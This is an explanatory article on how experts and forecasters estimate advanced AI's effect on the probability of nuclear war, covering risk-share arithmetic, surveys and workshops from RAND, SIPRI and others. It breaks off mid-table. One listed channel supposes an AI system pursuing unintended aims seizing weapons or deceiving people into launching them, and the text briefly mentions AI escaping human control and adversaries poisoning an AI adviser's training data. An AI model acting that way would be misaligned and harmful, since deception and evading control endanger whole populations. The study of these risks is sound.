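# How Experts and Forecasters Estimate the Effect of Advanced AI on the Probability of Nuclear War

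## What an estimate of AI's effect on nuclear war risk measures

An estimate of nuclear war risk gives the probability that states or other groups will use nuclear weapons, or fight a nuclear war of a stated size, within a stated number of years. There are too few past cases to calculate this probability from. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, note that in eighty years nuclear weapons have been used in combat in only one conflict, the Second World War, which leaves forecasters without the data they normally use to calibrate their skills. Researchers instead collect judgments from specialists in nuclear policy, AI researchers and people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Some of these judgments address the newer question of whether advanced AI makes nuclear war more likely and, if so, how much of the danger comes from AI.

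Few people have directly estimated how much advanced AI changes the probability of nuclear war. Most published figures are for the probability of nuclear war from all causes, or for the effect of one particular event or agreement, so readers have to infer AI's contribution. How much they can infer depends on exactly what the forecasters estimated.

### The channels

A channel is one route by which AI could change the probability of nuclear war. Several channels run through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. Six come up most often:

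- Early warning and decision support: software that interprets satellite and radar data, or advises leaders in a crisis, could signal an attack that is not happening, though better software could also expose a false alarm that a human crew would have believed.
- Tracking of hidden forces: submarines at sea and missiles on trucks survive a first strike because the enemy cannot find them, so AI that locates them gives one side a reason to strike and the other a reason to fire before it loses its weapons.
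- Automated launch: a state that wants its retaliation to survive the death of its leaders could let a machine release weapons with little or no human decision, and a malfunction could then start a war.
- Cyberattack on NC3: AI that finds and exploits software flaws could help an attacker blind or corrupt these systems, or lead a government to fear that someone already has.
- Shifts of power: a state that expects a rival's lead in AI to leave it defenceless may be tempted to strike while it still can.
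- Use by an AI system itself: a system pursuing aims that its operators did not intend could gain control of weapons or trick people into launching them.

The evidence on how AI could affect the risk of nuclear war is uneven. On shifts of power, for instance, *Great power conflict*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says only that international competition in advanced AI may increase the danger of a great-power war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts and skilled forecasters about a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and about missile submarines becoming easier to detect, which could result from AI or from better sensors.

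### The AI-attributable share

The AI-attributable share is the fraction of the probability of nuclear war that would be absent if advanced AI had no effect on it. Write P₁ for the probability with AI's effects and P₀ for the probability without them. Then

share = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁ = 1 − P₀/P₁ = 1 − 1/R, where R = P₁/P₀.

R is a relative risk, the probability of nuclear war with AI divided by the probability without it. If the risk is 4% without AI and 5% with it, R is 5/4, or 1.25, and the share is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%. The same rise can be described as one percentage point, a 25% increase or a 20% share, and a reader who mistakes the 25% increase for the share will overstate AI's part. If AI lowers the risk on balance, the share is negative. For example, if the risk is 5% without AI and 4% with it, R is 0.8 and the share is −25%.

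Estimating AI's share of the risk is useful partly because people can agree on the share while disagreeing widely about the level of risk. Kwong and colleagues recall that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their answers spanned seven orders of magnitude. Two people that far apart could still both think that AI accounts for a fifth of the risk.

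Published relative risks usually have a different denominator. Williams and colleagues divide a forecaster's probability given some event or policy by the same forecaster's unconditional probability, which already averages over whether it happens. The conversion is easy for a policy that would remove AI's whole effect. If the forecaster moves from 5% to 4%, the relative risk is 0.8 and AI's share of the risk is 1 − 0.8, again 20%.

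The conversion takes one more step when the event is uncertain. Suppose a forecaster puts nuclear war at 5%, gives a 10% chance that some AI development occurs, and would triple the 5% to 15% if it did. The 5% is a weighted average, 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × P₀, so P₀ is about 3.9% and the share is about 22%. In general, with a chance q of the event and a published relative risk r, the share is q(r − 1)/(1 − q). Using r = 3 as R in 1 − 1/R would give 67%, about three times the correct share. The calculation also assumes that the event causes the whole difference between 3.9% and 15%, which a conditional forecast does not imply.

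A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming that another happens. It can differ from the unconditional forecast partly because of what the other event reveals. Williams and colleagues give the example of an arms control agreement, which might lead a person to lower their forecast because it signals better relations, even if they think the agreement itself does nothing. Similarly, news that a state had automated its launch orders would alarm most forecasters, partly because of the danger of automation itself and partly because only a frightened government would adopt it. Williams and colleagues told participants to count only causal effects in questions about policies, but in questions about events they asked how the forecast would change on learning of the event. The answers about events should therefore be read more cautiously as estimates of causal effect.

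### Four quantities that people confuse

As an illustration, AI develops as expected in 100 equally likely futures, and nuclear war breaks out in five of them. Two of those wars would not have happened without AI, and the other three would have happened anyway. In one other future, AI prevents a war, for example by exposing a false alarm. Without AI, there would have been four wars (the three that would have happened anyway and the one AI prevented), so the probability of war is 4% without AI and 5% with it, as above.

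The chance of a nuclear war that involves AI could be the full 5%, because almost any war will involve AI once armed forces use it for logistics, intelligence and targeting. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from this figure about whether AI would cause a nuclear war.

The increase that AI causes is one percentage point, P₁ − P₀.

If a war has happened, the chance that AI caused it is 40%. It would be harder to tell whether AI caused an actual war. Under the ordinary but-for test used in law, AI caused a war if the war would not have happened without it. If AI raised the chance of a particular war from 50% to 80%, nobody could say with confidence whether that war met the test. A stricter version, which counts AI as a cause only if the war would have been extremely unlikely without it, would exclude that war, even though AI added to the risk.

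Different AI policies would reduce the risk of nuclear war by different amounts. If states have an even chance of honouring an agreement that would prevent one of the two wars caused by AI, the agreement cuts the risk by 10%, from 5% to 4.5%. A ban on all military AI that worked perfectly would cut it by 20%, to 4%, because it would prevent both of those wars but allow the one that AI prevents. Rules that stopped every harmful use and kept the protective one would cut it by 40%, to 3%. None of these percentages is the single correct share of nuclear risk due to AI, and a forecaster who thinks a given treaty would achieve little may still think AI very dangerous.

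The 20% is also the net share, in which the war that AI prevents offsets one that it starts, and the 40% is the gross harmful share, which counts only the wars it starts. If AI had prevented two wars in the example, the net share would be zero and the gross harmful share would still be 40%. Two experts who answer "20%" and "40%" to a loosely worded question about AI's contribution may therefore hold identical views, and an expert who answers "no effect" may mean either that AI does nothing or that its effects cancel.

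### What counts as nuclear war

Forecasters also have different outcomes in mind. The broadest is any use of a nuclear weapon, but "use" needs a definition. Kwong and colleagues counted every detonation outside a state's own territory, including a remote test, after finding no clean way to separate tests, demonstrations and attacks. They imagine a "test" high over international waters whose electromagnetic pulse damages an adversary's ships but kills nobody. In early 2015, American, Russian and European security experts answered questions about nuclear use, nuclear exchange and nuclear war for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rising Nuclear Dangers*. Nearly all thought use in the Euro-Atlantic region had become more likely but was still improbable.

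Higher thresholds restrict the question to catastrophes. Williams and colleagues asked about nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022, asked about the loss of at least 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people. Over the same period, the probability can only fall as the threshold rises, but AI's share of it could rise or fall, so a share inferred at one threshold cannot be assumed to hold at another. A malfunction that sets off one weapon adds to the probability of "any use" but barely changes the probability of 10 million deaths. A false warning of a massive attack could provoke massive retaliation, so it could account for more of the risk at higher thresholds.

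How a detonation comes about also matters. Williams and colleagues take three definitions from a 2012 paper by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler. In an accidental detonation, safeguards or procedures fail and a weapon explodes without direction from leaders. In an inadvertent one, leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. In a deliberate one, leaders decide to attack based on accurate information. War caused by a false warning from AI is inadvertent, while AI that finds submarines mostly makes a deliberate attack more attractive. A launch by an AI system acting on its own doesn't fit these definitions well. It would seem to count as accidental because no leader directs it, but the weapon need not have gone off by chance.

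Most surveys report the median forecast, which is less affected by extreme answers than the mean. But an AI share calculated from published medians is at best an approximation, because it can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual shares. For example, if three forecasters put the risk without AI at 1%, 4% and 10%, and the risk with AI at 2%, 4% and 11%, both group medians are 4%, which suggests a share of zero. Their individual shares are 50%, 0% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

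### Surveys of nuclear risk before 2022

Three older surveys often serve as reference points. None of them asked about AI.

In 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, asked 34 forecasters how likely it was that someone would use one or more nuclear weapons in combat, against a real target and not as a warning shot. Eleven of them were experts who had written on nuclear weapons or proliferation. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experts' average was 5% for the next 10 years, 11% for 25, 29% for 50 and 40% for 100. The non-experts' averages were 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%. Williams and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, describe the 29% as a median and the question as one from both 1988 and 1997, but the 2023 paper reports the figure as a mean, from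 1997 only.

The estimate is imprecise. The standard deviation was 27 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. An expert average of 5% over ten years therefore suggests that about half of the eleven experts answered zero and half answered 10%.

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 non-proliferation and security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives a median estimate of 20%, from 79 answers, for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. The mean was 29.2%, raised by high answers that included four of 100%. CBS News reported the means as the experts' estimate.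 Of the 85 respondents, 67 (79%) thought a nuclear attack by terrorists was likelier than one by a government, so the 20% is a poor baseline for the channels above, most of which concern states. Respondents said only which was likelier, so the 79% is not an estimate of terrorism's share of the risk.

In 2015 the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, asked 50 national security experts for the probability of a nuclear war that would kill more people than the Second World War, which killed around 80 million. Williams and colleagues give the result as 5% in their text and 6.8% in a table, and call both medians. PS21 (2015) announced 6.8%, over 20 years in one sentence and 25 in another. Apps (2015), then PS21's director, repeats 6.8% over 20 years in *Is the risk of nuclear war rising*. These figures are consistent if 6.8% is the midpoint between a median of 5% and a mean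 of about 8.5%, which seems to be how PS21 combined its answers. In that case, 5% is the number to compare with other medians, and the horizon is more likely 20 years than 25.

Estimates for periods of different lengths can be compared by converting each to the constant yearly risk f that would produce the same total. Over T years the total risk is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a constant 1% a year gives about 63% over a century. The last column below shows the yearly risk calculated from each median, or from the mean for the 1997 survey.

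| Survey | Outcome | Period | Median | Mean | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues, 11 experts, 1997 | Any use in combat | 50 years | not reported | 29% | 0.7% |
| Lugar, 79 experts, 2004–05 | Any attack with a nuclear explosion | 10 years | 20% | 29.2% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 50 experts, 2015 | War killing over 80 million | 20 years | 5% | about 8.5% | 0.3% |

Scouras's *Framing the Questions* reviews the Lugar survey alongside other estimates and finds that they differ widely. Some of the variation reflects disagreement about the world, and some clearly comes from asking different questions. For example, the PS21 panel gave a 17% chance that a non-state group would detonate a nuclear device within 20 years, well above its estimate for a major war.

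The "without AI" probability, P₀, has to come from the same forecaster, on the same date and for the same outcome, as the estimate that includes AI's effects. Subtracting an earlier survey's estimate from a newer one would not isolate the effect of AI, because the panels, thresholds and periods all changed between surveys, and so did relations between the nuclear powers.

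## Expert workshops and opinion polls that give no probability

Much of what specialists have said about AI and nuclear war comes from workshops. An organisation invites a few dozen people for a day or two, gives them scenarios and writes up the discussion. The organisers rarely ask for numerical estimates. Their reports are the best source on how AI could raise or lower the risk, but journalists have sometimes quoted them as though they also gave the probability of war.

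### RAND's workshops of 2017

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation that has long worked on nuclear strategy, held three workshops in May and June 2017 on whether AI would make the nuclear balance more or less stable by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018) report the discussions and add their own analysis in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*

The meetings had 16, 19 and 15 participants. Many at the first were RAND researchers. At the second, seven people described their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. The third included officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department, and most of its AI specialists worked on policy. Every institution that Geist and Lohn name is American, and their account of Russian fears relies on Russian military writing and state media.

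The first group worked through four futures: Russia gains a large lead in strategic weapons, China reaches parity with the United States and Russia, Pakistan stops an Indian invasion with tactical nuclear weapons, and a collapsing North Korean regime attacks its neighbours. Participants specified each side's forces and looked for uses of AI that the nuclear powers would want. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably destabilise a standoff, but also suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising countermeasure.

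Geist and Lohn found that experts disagreed about how far AI would progress and how it would affect nuclear forces. They set aside the possibility that progress would stall, because little would change, and the possibility that machines would outmatch humans at everything, because the machines would then either save humanity or destroy it and nuclear policy would hardly matter. They concentrated on the cases in between, where AI is far more capable than in 2017 but still makes mistakes and is still worse than people at some things.

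Geist and Lohn describe three camps in that middle ground. "Complacents" think the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance are too hard even for advanced AI, because the data are poor and the enemy uses decoys. "Alarmists" think AI could do enough to frighten an adversary, or could fail disastrously in use, and some would keep it out of nuclear decisions altogether. "Subversionists" focus on how easily an enemy can fool AI, which could help or harm stability depending on who fools whom. Geist and Lohn suspect that their participants were more interested in AI safety than most people in the field, so Complacents may have been underrepresented.

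### Finding missiles on trucks

Geist and Lohn's first detailed example is the hunt for mobile missile launchers. The attacker has to find a launcher and hit it before it drives away. AI could greatly help with finding it by combining satellite, drone and other data, but the launcher keeps moving while the weapon is in flight. If the launcher can drive in any direction, the area where it might be grows with the square of the flight time, so cutting the flight time from ten minutes to five reduces that area to a quarter.

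In an unpublished RAND model, an attacker whose missiles take ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to cover one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it, and even conventional weapons might be enough if fired from a few minutes away.

So a credible threat needs forces close to the launchers as well as good AI, and the defender would probably notice those forces arriving. The opportunity to strike would last only minutes, which would pressure the attacker to use it and the defender to fire first. Geist and Lohn see some hope in the need for nearby forces, because states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away. Participants also thought sensor platforms would be easier to monitor than AI itself.

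Participants in the second workshop disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's missiles. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to make fakes that another cannot detect, thought states would be able to fool the trackers. It isn't obvious which group's judgment should count for more.

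### AI as an adviser in a crisis

In the other case, an AI system has no connection to the launchers and only advises leaders on whether to escalate. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI would play parts of military wargames better than any human. Commanders who had seen this would probably trust its advice at least as much as a human adviser's. Some participants were sure that leaders would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war. Others could easily imagine it, and younger participants seemed more comfortable with the idea.

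Geist and Lohn worry that this trust might be misplaced. Nobody has data from a real nuclear exchange to train the system on, although human advisers have the same problem. More importantly, an enemy has a strong incentive to corrupt the advice. It could hack the system, tamper with its training data, or behave in ways that mislead it after training. For example, an enemy might think it had found a pattern of launches that the system would classify as harmless, and attack expecting no retaliation. That belief could start a war even if it were wrong.

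A reliable adviser, however, could prevent human errors. Geist and Lohn describe what they call a highly optimistic possibility, in which a state shares its advisory algorithm with its adversary so that each can see what the other would treat as a provocation. Sharing the algorithm might make miscalculation almost impossible, but it would also show the adversary exactly how far it could go without provoking the other state.

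### "Modest" progress and the year 2040

RAND's most quoted claim, as Gizmodo reported it, is that AI could worsen the strains on nuclear stability by 2040 "even with only modest rates of technical progress". Geist and Lohn define strategic stability as a situation in which adversaries have no significant incentive to provoke each other. AI could weaken that stability without making a nuclear war winnable, just by making a state doubt that its weapons would survive to retaliate.

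A state can start to doubt this long before the threat is real, because it can't see how well a rival's tracking system works and has to plan for the possibility that the system works well. Armed forces have also wanted the components of such systems, such as automated target recognition, for decades, so small improvements could be enough to make them usable.

Geist and Lohn give the example of Russia, which once planned to rely on truck-mounted missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It is now investing in silo-based missiles again because it worries that the United States might learn to find the trucks. Since silos are easy to target, Russia would probably have to launch these missiles while an attack was under way, which would leave its leaders less time to recognise a false alarm. AI was only one of several American technologies behind these worries, so the case is better evidence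 that fear of a technology can change a country's arsenal than that AI has already changed one.

To get from weaker stability to a probability of war, someone would have to estimate how often serious crises occur and how many more of them would now end in nuclear use. Geist and Lohn don't attempt this, and they write that nobody can yet predict which of their scenarios, if any, will happen. Workshop participants also expected the danger to be greatest just after AI makes something new possible, then to fall as the systems improve and eventually make fewer mistakes than people. If they are right, AI could raise the risk of nuclear war in one decade and lower it in a later one.

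The paper gives no probability of nuclear war, but several headlines read like forecasts. Browne's CNBC story was titled *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns*, and City AM's *AI could cause a nuclear war by 2040* said war could come "as early as 2040". That year was the end of the period that RAND had asked workshop participants to consider. City AM also reported that RAND had warned of malicious computers, and Fox News' *Doomsday AI machines could lead to nuclear war, think tank paper warns* had a similar theme, but Geist and Lohn dismiss malevolent machines as a Hollywood nightmare. Defense One's headline, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, was closer to what they wrote.

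### SIPRI's workshops with Chinese, Russian and South Asian experts

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ran a two-year project that drew on a much wider range of countries, with workshops and other events in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo, New York, Geneva and Seoul. According to the EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*, the last workshop brought together more than 25 experts from 11 countries, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia. SIPRI also published three volumes of essays by regional experts, covering the Euro-Atlantic area, East Asia and South Asia.

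In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, which presents the project's findings, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) judge it too early to determine AI's net effect on nuclear risk. They expect the direction to vary by country. If a dominant power uses AI to improve its nuclear forces, a weaker rival may lose confidence in its own deterrent. Improvements by the weaker side may instead make the two more equally vulnerable, which is usually good for stability. They also expect nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly, but warn that a rival's investment in AI, even for non-nuclear purposes, could alarm a state well before anyone deploys the results.

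They find it hard to imagine AI alone being the determining trigger for nuclear use, and think that political tension, lack of communication and poor signalling would matter at least as much. That view doesn't imply that AI's share of the risk is low. Suppose there are ten equally likely wars, all of which need a political crisis to start, and four of which also need a false warning from AI. Removing the crises would prevent all ten wars and removing AI would prevent four, so AI's share of the risk is 40%, even though politics matters more and AI is never enough by itself. Shares can add up to more than 100% when the same war needs more than one cause.

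Transcend Media Service's *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence Contribute to Nuclear Risk* quotes Petr Topychkanov, one of the report's authors, warning against both overestimating the danger from AI and underestimating the risk of doing nothing.

In June 2025, SIPRI held a workshop on priorities concerning AI and nuclear weapons. In September it brought diplomats and experts to Stockholm, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. They spent two days on three scenarios and discussed whether military AI creates new risks of escalation or worsens old ones. In a paper published that June, SIPRI (2025) stresses the importance of AI outside the nuclear forces, in systems that advise commanders and in autonomous weapons that could threaten an enemy's nuclear arsenal. A ban on AI in NC3 would therefore leave part of the danger in place.

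### The 2025 exercise on nuclear command and control

On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, gathered more than 60 people in Washington to discuss the next five years of AI in NC3. According to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), they included Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, serving officers responsible for nuclear systems, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir.

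The organisers started from two uncertainties, how far states would build AI into NC3 and what international rules would govern it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) sets out the four worlds they constructed:

- AI Stability Zone: AI is deeply embedded in NC3, but almost all nuclear-armed states accept common rules, including a ban on AI changing or recommending nuclear target lists.
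- AI Arms Race: states adopt AI quickly without shared rules, and systems update target lists in real time.
- Human-Controlled Stability: states keep AI to support work such as logistics and maintenance, though some quietly hedge.
- Asymmetric Instability: the United States and China are cautious, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea adopt AI aggressively.

Each group had to summarise its world in a sentence and list the eight to ten decisions or events that would bring it about by 2030. The groups then identified the main risks and opportunities in their worlds, and asked how guardrails could reduce the risks and how a military could gain an advantage safely. They also considered how AI would affect warning of an attack, the updating of targets and advice for commanders, and ended with the questions that most needed research.

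IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, concluded afterwards that military purchasing can't keep up with innovation, and that the people who operate NC3 are reluctant to add powerful new tools because they distrust the data. But he expects AI to gradually enter many of these systems, including those used for warning, merging intelligence, planning and choosing communication routes. He said states still lack ways to establish credibility and signal their intentions as this happens.

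None of this shows how likely each world is. The organisers asked participants not to "fight the scenario", which is sensible for exploring it but meant that nobody was there to dispute the premises. Three of the four worlds include past false alarms, misclassifications or near misses caused by AI, and in the fourth AI is already shortening the time for decisions. A group that found AI dangerous in these worlds was therefore partly repeating the organisers' premises.

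### Meetings in 2026

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by scientists who built the first atomic bombs, hosted a discussion among more than 60 people in Washington. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that they reached no single view on whether AI will make the nuclear domain safer or more dangerous. Participants thought the answer depended on how AI is used, with less risk in weapons research and potentially extreme risk in supporting decisions on nuclear use. They also thought that many of the dangerous uses have beneficial counterparts. For instance, using AI to combine early-warning data could add errors, while using it to analyze surveillance better could reduce them.

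The experts worried most consistently about speed. One panellist argued that slow human communication can itself calm a crisis, because it gives diplomats time to work and leaders time to reconsider. If this is right, AI could increase the risk even when its answers are more accurate than a human's, because the answers arrive sooner and leaders feel they have to act on them.

Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, held a smaller meeting of 20 specialists in Rome in July. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) notes that any time AI saves in processing information may be taken up by checking its results. Participants were also wary of the reassurance that a human would stay "in the loop", because the person who approves a recommendation may have control only in name if AI has selected the information and framed the options. They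 saw benefits for arms control, such as help in identifying nuclear tests, but noted that the same surveillance could expose a state's forces and make that state more fearful.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War met in and near Rome in the same week. APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific network on nuclear policy, lists Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear policy, and Manpreet Sethi, an Indian nuclear strategist, among the participants. More than 200 people attended, and the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration they adopted. The declaration is a call for action by people who came to support such a call, so it is weak evidence of what specialists in general believe.

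### Agreement that AI is coming

Specialists agree much more about whether AI will enter nuclear systems than about what it will do there. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the adoption of recent AI advances in nuclear forces was now a question of when, how and by whom, rather than whether. Reiner expected something similar in 2025, and participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting took for granted that parts of NC3 already use AI. Participants at that meeting and at Pugwash's also supported keeping AI from making the decision to launch.

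The first point of agreement is not an estimate of risk, because someone who is certain that AI will be used in NC3 may expect it only to schedule maintenance.

### The sceptical view

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article on the website of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Leo Keay argues that both the hype and the fear about AI are misplaced. He expects AI's main influence to be on how people think about escalation. He gives language models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then has them play through future wars hundreds of times, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, a state tends to use nuclear weapons first when it is about to lose a regional conventional war, rather than when the state is collapsing. The nuclear use usually stays limited, and decisive victories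 are uncommon. Keay thinks such exercises could help leaders find the points where escalation gets out of control.

Keay's case for AI as an analytical tool is reasonable, but it doesn't support the title. He uses the simulations to explore how wars escalate, and says they aren't meant to predict. He insists that humans must keep control of the decision, but doesn't address a human who decides because of a false warning, or one who fears that AI has exposed the country's submarines. His main finding could even contradict the title, because if states turn to nuclear weapons when they are losing a conventional war, AI that helps one side win quickly could make nuclear use more likely.

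I find the doubts of other specialists more persuasive. RAND's Complacents point to poor data and decoys, Reiner to operators who distrust new tools, and Boulanin and colleagues to slow adoption.

Together they suggest that AI will reach the most sensitive functions late and work less well there than its promoters expect. The usual reply is that an adversary responds to what it fears AI can do, and that military AI outside the nuclear forces can cause that fear without any change to NC3. This reply applies to AI that tracks hidden missiles. It is a much weaker reason to expect that AI will soon produce false warnings or bad advice, because a state would first have to install the system and rely on it.

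### How far a workshop can be trusted

Workshops are good at identifying ways AI could affect the risk of nuclear war. When people from different fields talk to each other, they can spot dangers that are otherwise easy to miss, such as a tracking system that almost works or a human who approves every recommendation on the screen. Workshops also show the range of opinion, at least among those invited.

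Workshops are much worse at showing how common each opinion is. Geist and Lohn write that participants "appeared to agree" that advanced AI could severely compromise stability, but this is the organisers' impression, not a count. They also left participants unnamed under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what they heard but not who said it. Outsiders therefore can't check how balanced the group was. Pugwash states that its report is not a consensus. Organisers also choose the guests, and people who think AI hardly matters to nuclear risk have little reason to attend.

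Workshops also don't establish whether AI raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war, or by how much. Two experts could agree that AI "could" undermine deterrence even if one put AI's share of nuclear war risk at 5% and the other at 60%. Listing more dangers than benefits doesn't show that AI raises the risk overall, because one benefit, such as fewer false alarms, might outweigh several dangers.

It is also unclear who is best placed to judge. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting said that policymakers often don't understand what current models can do, and that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which industry participants kept looking to government participants to use powerful AI tools decisively. The government participants replied that industry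 had the expertise and that the tools were untrustworthy.

### The 2022 poll of language-technology researchers

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues polled researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* In the poll, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Because the question asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible, the result doesn't show how likely respondents thought it was.

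The 36% is the proportion of respondents who agreed that a disaster was plausible. Someone who thought the chance was one in a hundred could agree, and so could someone who thought it was one in two. People sometimes misread the figure as a 36% chance of disaster, or as a finding about AI starting a nuclear war.

The question uses nuclear war only as a measure of how bad the catastrophe would be. A respondent who believed that AI has no effect on nuclear risk could still agree, thinking of an engineered pandemic or of AI systems that escape human control. Another could expect AI to make nuclear war more likely, for example by helping one state find another's submarines, but disagree because human leaders would make the fatal decision. The poll therefore doesn't estimate AI's share of nuclear war risk or show whether the researchers thought AI would raise or lower it.

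## Surveys that ask nuclear experts for probabilities

Surveys can supply the probabilities that workshops leave out. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, and the Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risk, asked a large group of nuclear experts for probabilities. Williams and colleagues, who report the results, asked how much an agreement to restrict AI in NC3 would reduce the risk, and how the experts' forecasts would change after several events that AI could help to bring about. They didn't ask what the risk would be without AI, but with some assumptions, the answers give a rough idea of AI's share of the risk.

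### Who took part

The researchers first interviewed 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy, mainly to learn what would change their minds about the risk. They used the interviews to write two surveys. The first ran from March to May 2024 and asked about the overall risk and about events that might happen by 2030. The second ran from June to August and asked about 23 policies.

Experts needed at least five years of work relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a graduate degree. Williams and colleagues emailed 514 people and asked possible participants to nominate others, including two who would largely disagree with them. The first survey was completed by 110 experts, and 109 completed both. Of the 41 "superforecasters" who took part, 39 completed both surveys. Superforecasters were people who had forecast more accurately than experts and intelligence analysts in scored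 tournaments, or who had since shown similar skill.

Participants put much more work into their answers than poll respondents usually do. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys (about 7.5 for experts and 13 for superforecasters) and wrote around 4,200 words of explanation.

The experts knew about nuclear weapons but were not required to know about AI. Their most common fields of study were international relations, security studies and political science, and most worked at universities or think tanks. A quarter were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan, but very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia, and the survey was available only in English. It therefore includes few responses from people with inside knowledge of Russian, Chinese or North Korean nuclear forces, whose use of AI most worries many Western specialists.

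### The overall risk

The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period, which Williams and colleagues call a nuclear catastrophe. They also asked 401 members of the American public this question in a shorter survey. The last column below shows each median spread evenly over the years from mid-2024 to the start of 2045.

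| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

The experts differed more from each other than the median expert did from the median superforecaster. A quarter of the experts put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 1%.

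Participants who gave high forecasts pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technologies and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low forecasts pointed to the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, the deterrent effect of retaliation and better safety mechanisms. Some also thought that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities, and that this was unlikely even if someone used a nuclear weapon.

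Kwong and colleagues distinguish this kind of forecast, about an event anywhere in the world over many years, from a forecast of whether a particular crisis will turn nuclear. In the 2024 answers, the experts spread the risk fairly evenly across possible conflicts involving Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Any share of the risk attributed to AI from those answers is therefore an average over very different conflicts, and AI could matter a lot in one and hardly at all in another.

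### What the agreement on AI would do

The most useful question for estimating AI's share comes from the second survey. It concerns an agreement between the P5, the five nuclear-armed states that are permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). In their tables Williams and colleagues call it "AI risk assessment", but the full description includes a good deal more than an assessment:

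- The P5 develop a shared framework for judging how risky it is to put a given AI model into NC3. The framework considers the model itself (how transparent it is, how often it makes errors, how well aligned it is and how easily someone could hack it) and its use (how important the task is and how much the system does on its own).
- They use the framework to decide which applications count as high-risk.
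- They start discussions on reducing the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks on NC3.
- They agree to a moratorium on the high-risk applications. Other uses of AI in NC3 can continue.

The agreement would count as implemented if, before 1 January 2027, the P5 had developed or approved a framework and declared a moratorium on "some applications" of AI in NC3. This is a weak requirement because the moratorium would apply only to uses whose risk all five states find unacceptable, so any one of them could exempt a system it valued. The description also doesn't provide for inspections, although the descriptions of two other policies, a nuclear test ban and a ban on producing material for bombs, do.

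The background note that participants read calls today's AI "error-prone" and its workings "largely inscrutable", and doesn't mention any way AI could make NC3 safer. Participants with no prior opinion about AI in NC3 might have inferred from this that it makes NC3 more dangerous.

### The answers

Participants estimated how each of six general policies would change their forecast probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. A relative risk of 0.8 means the policy would cut that probability by a fifth.

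| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| AI framework and moratorium | 0.8 | 0.93 |
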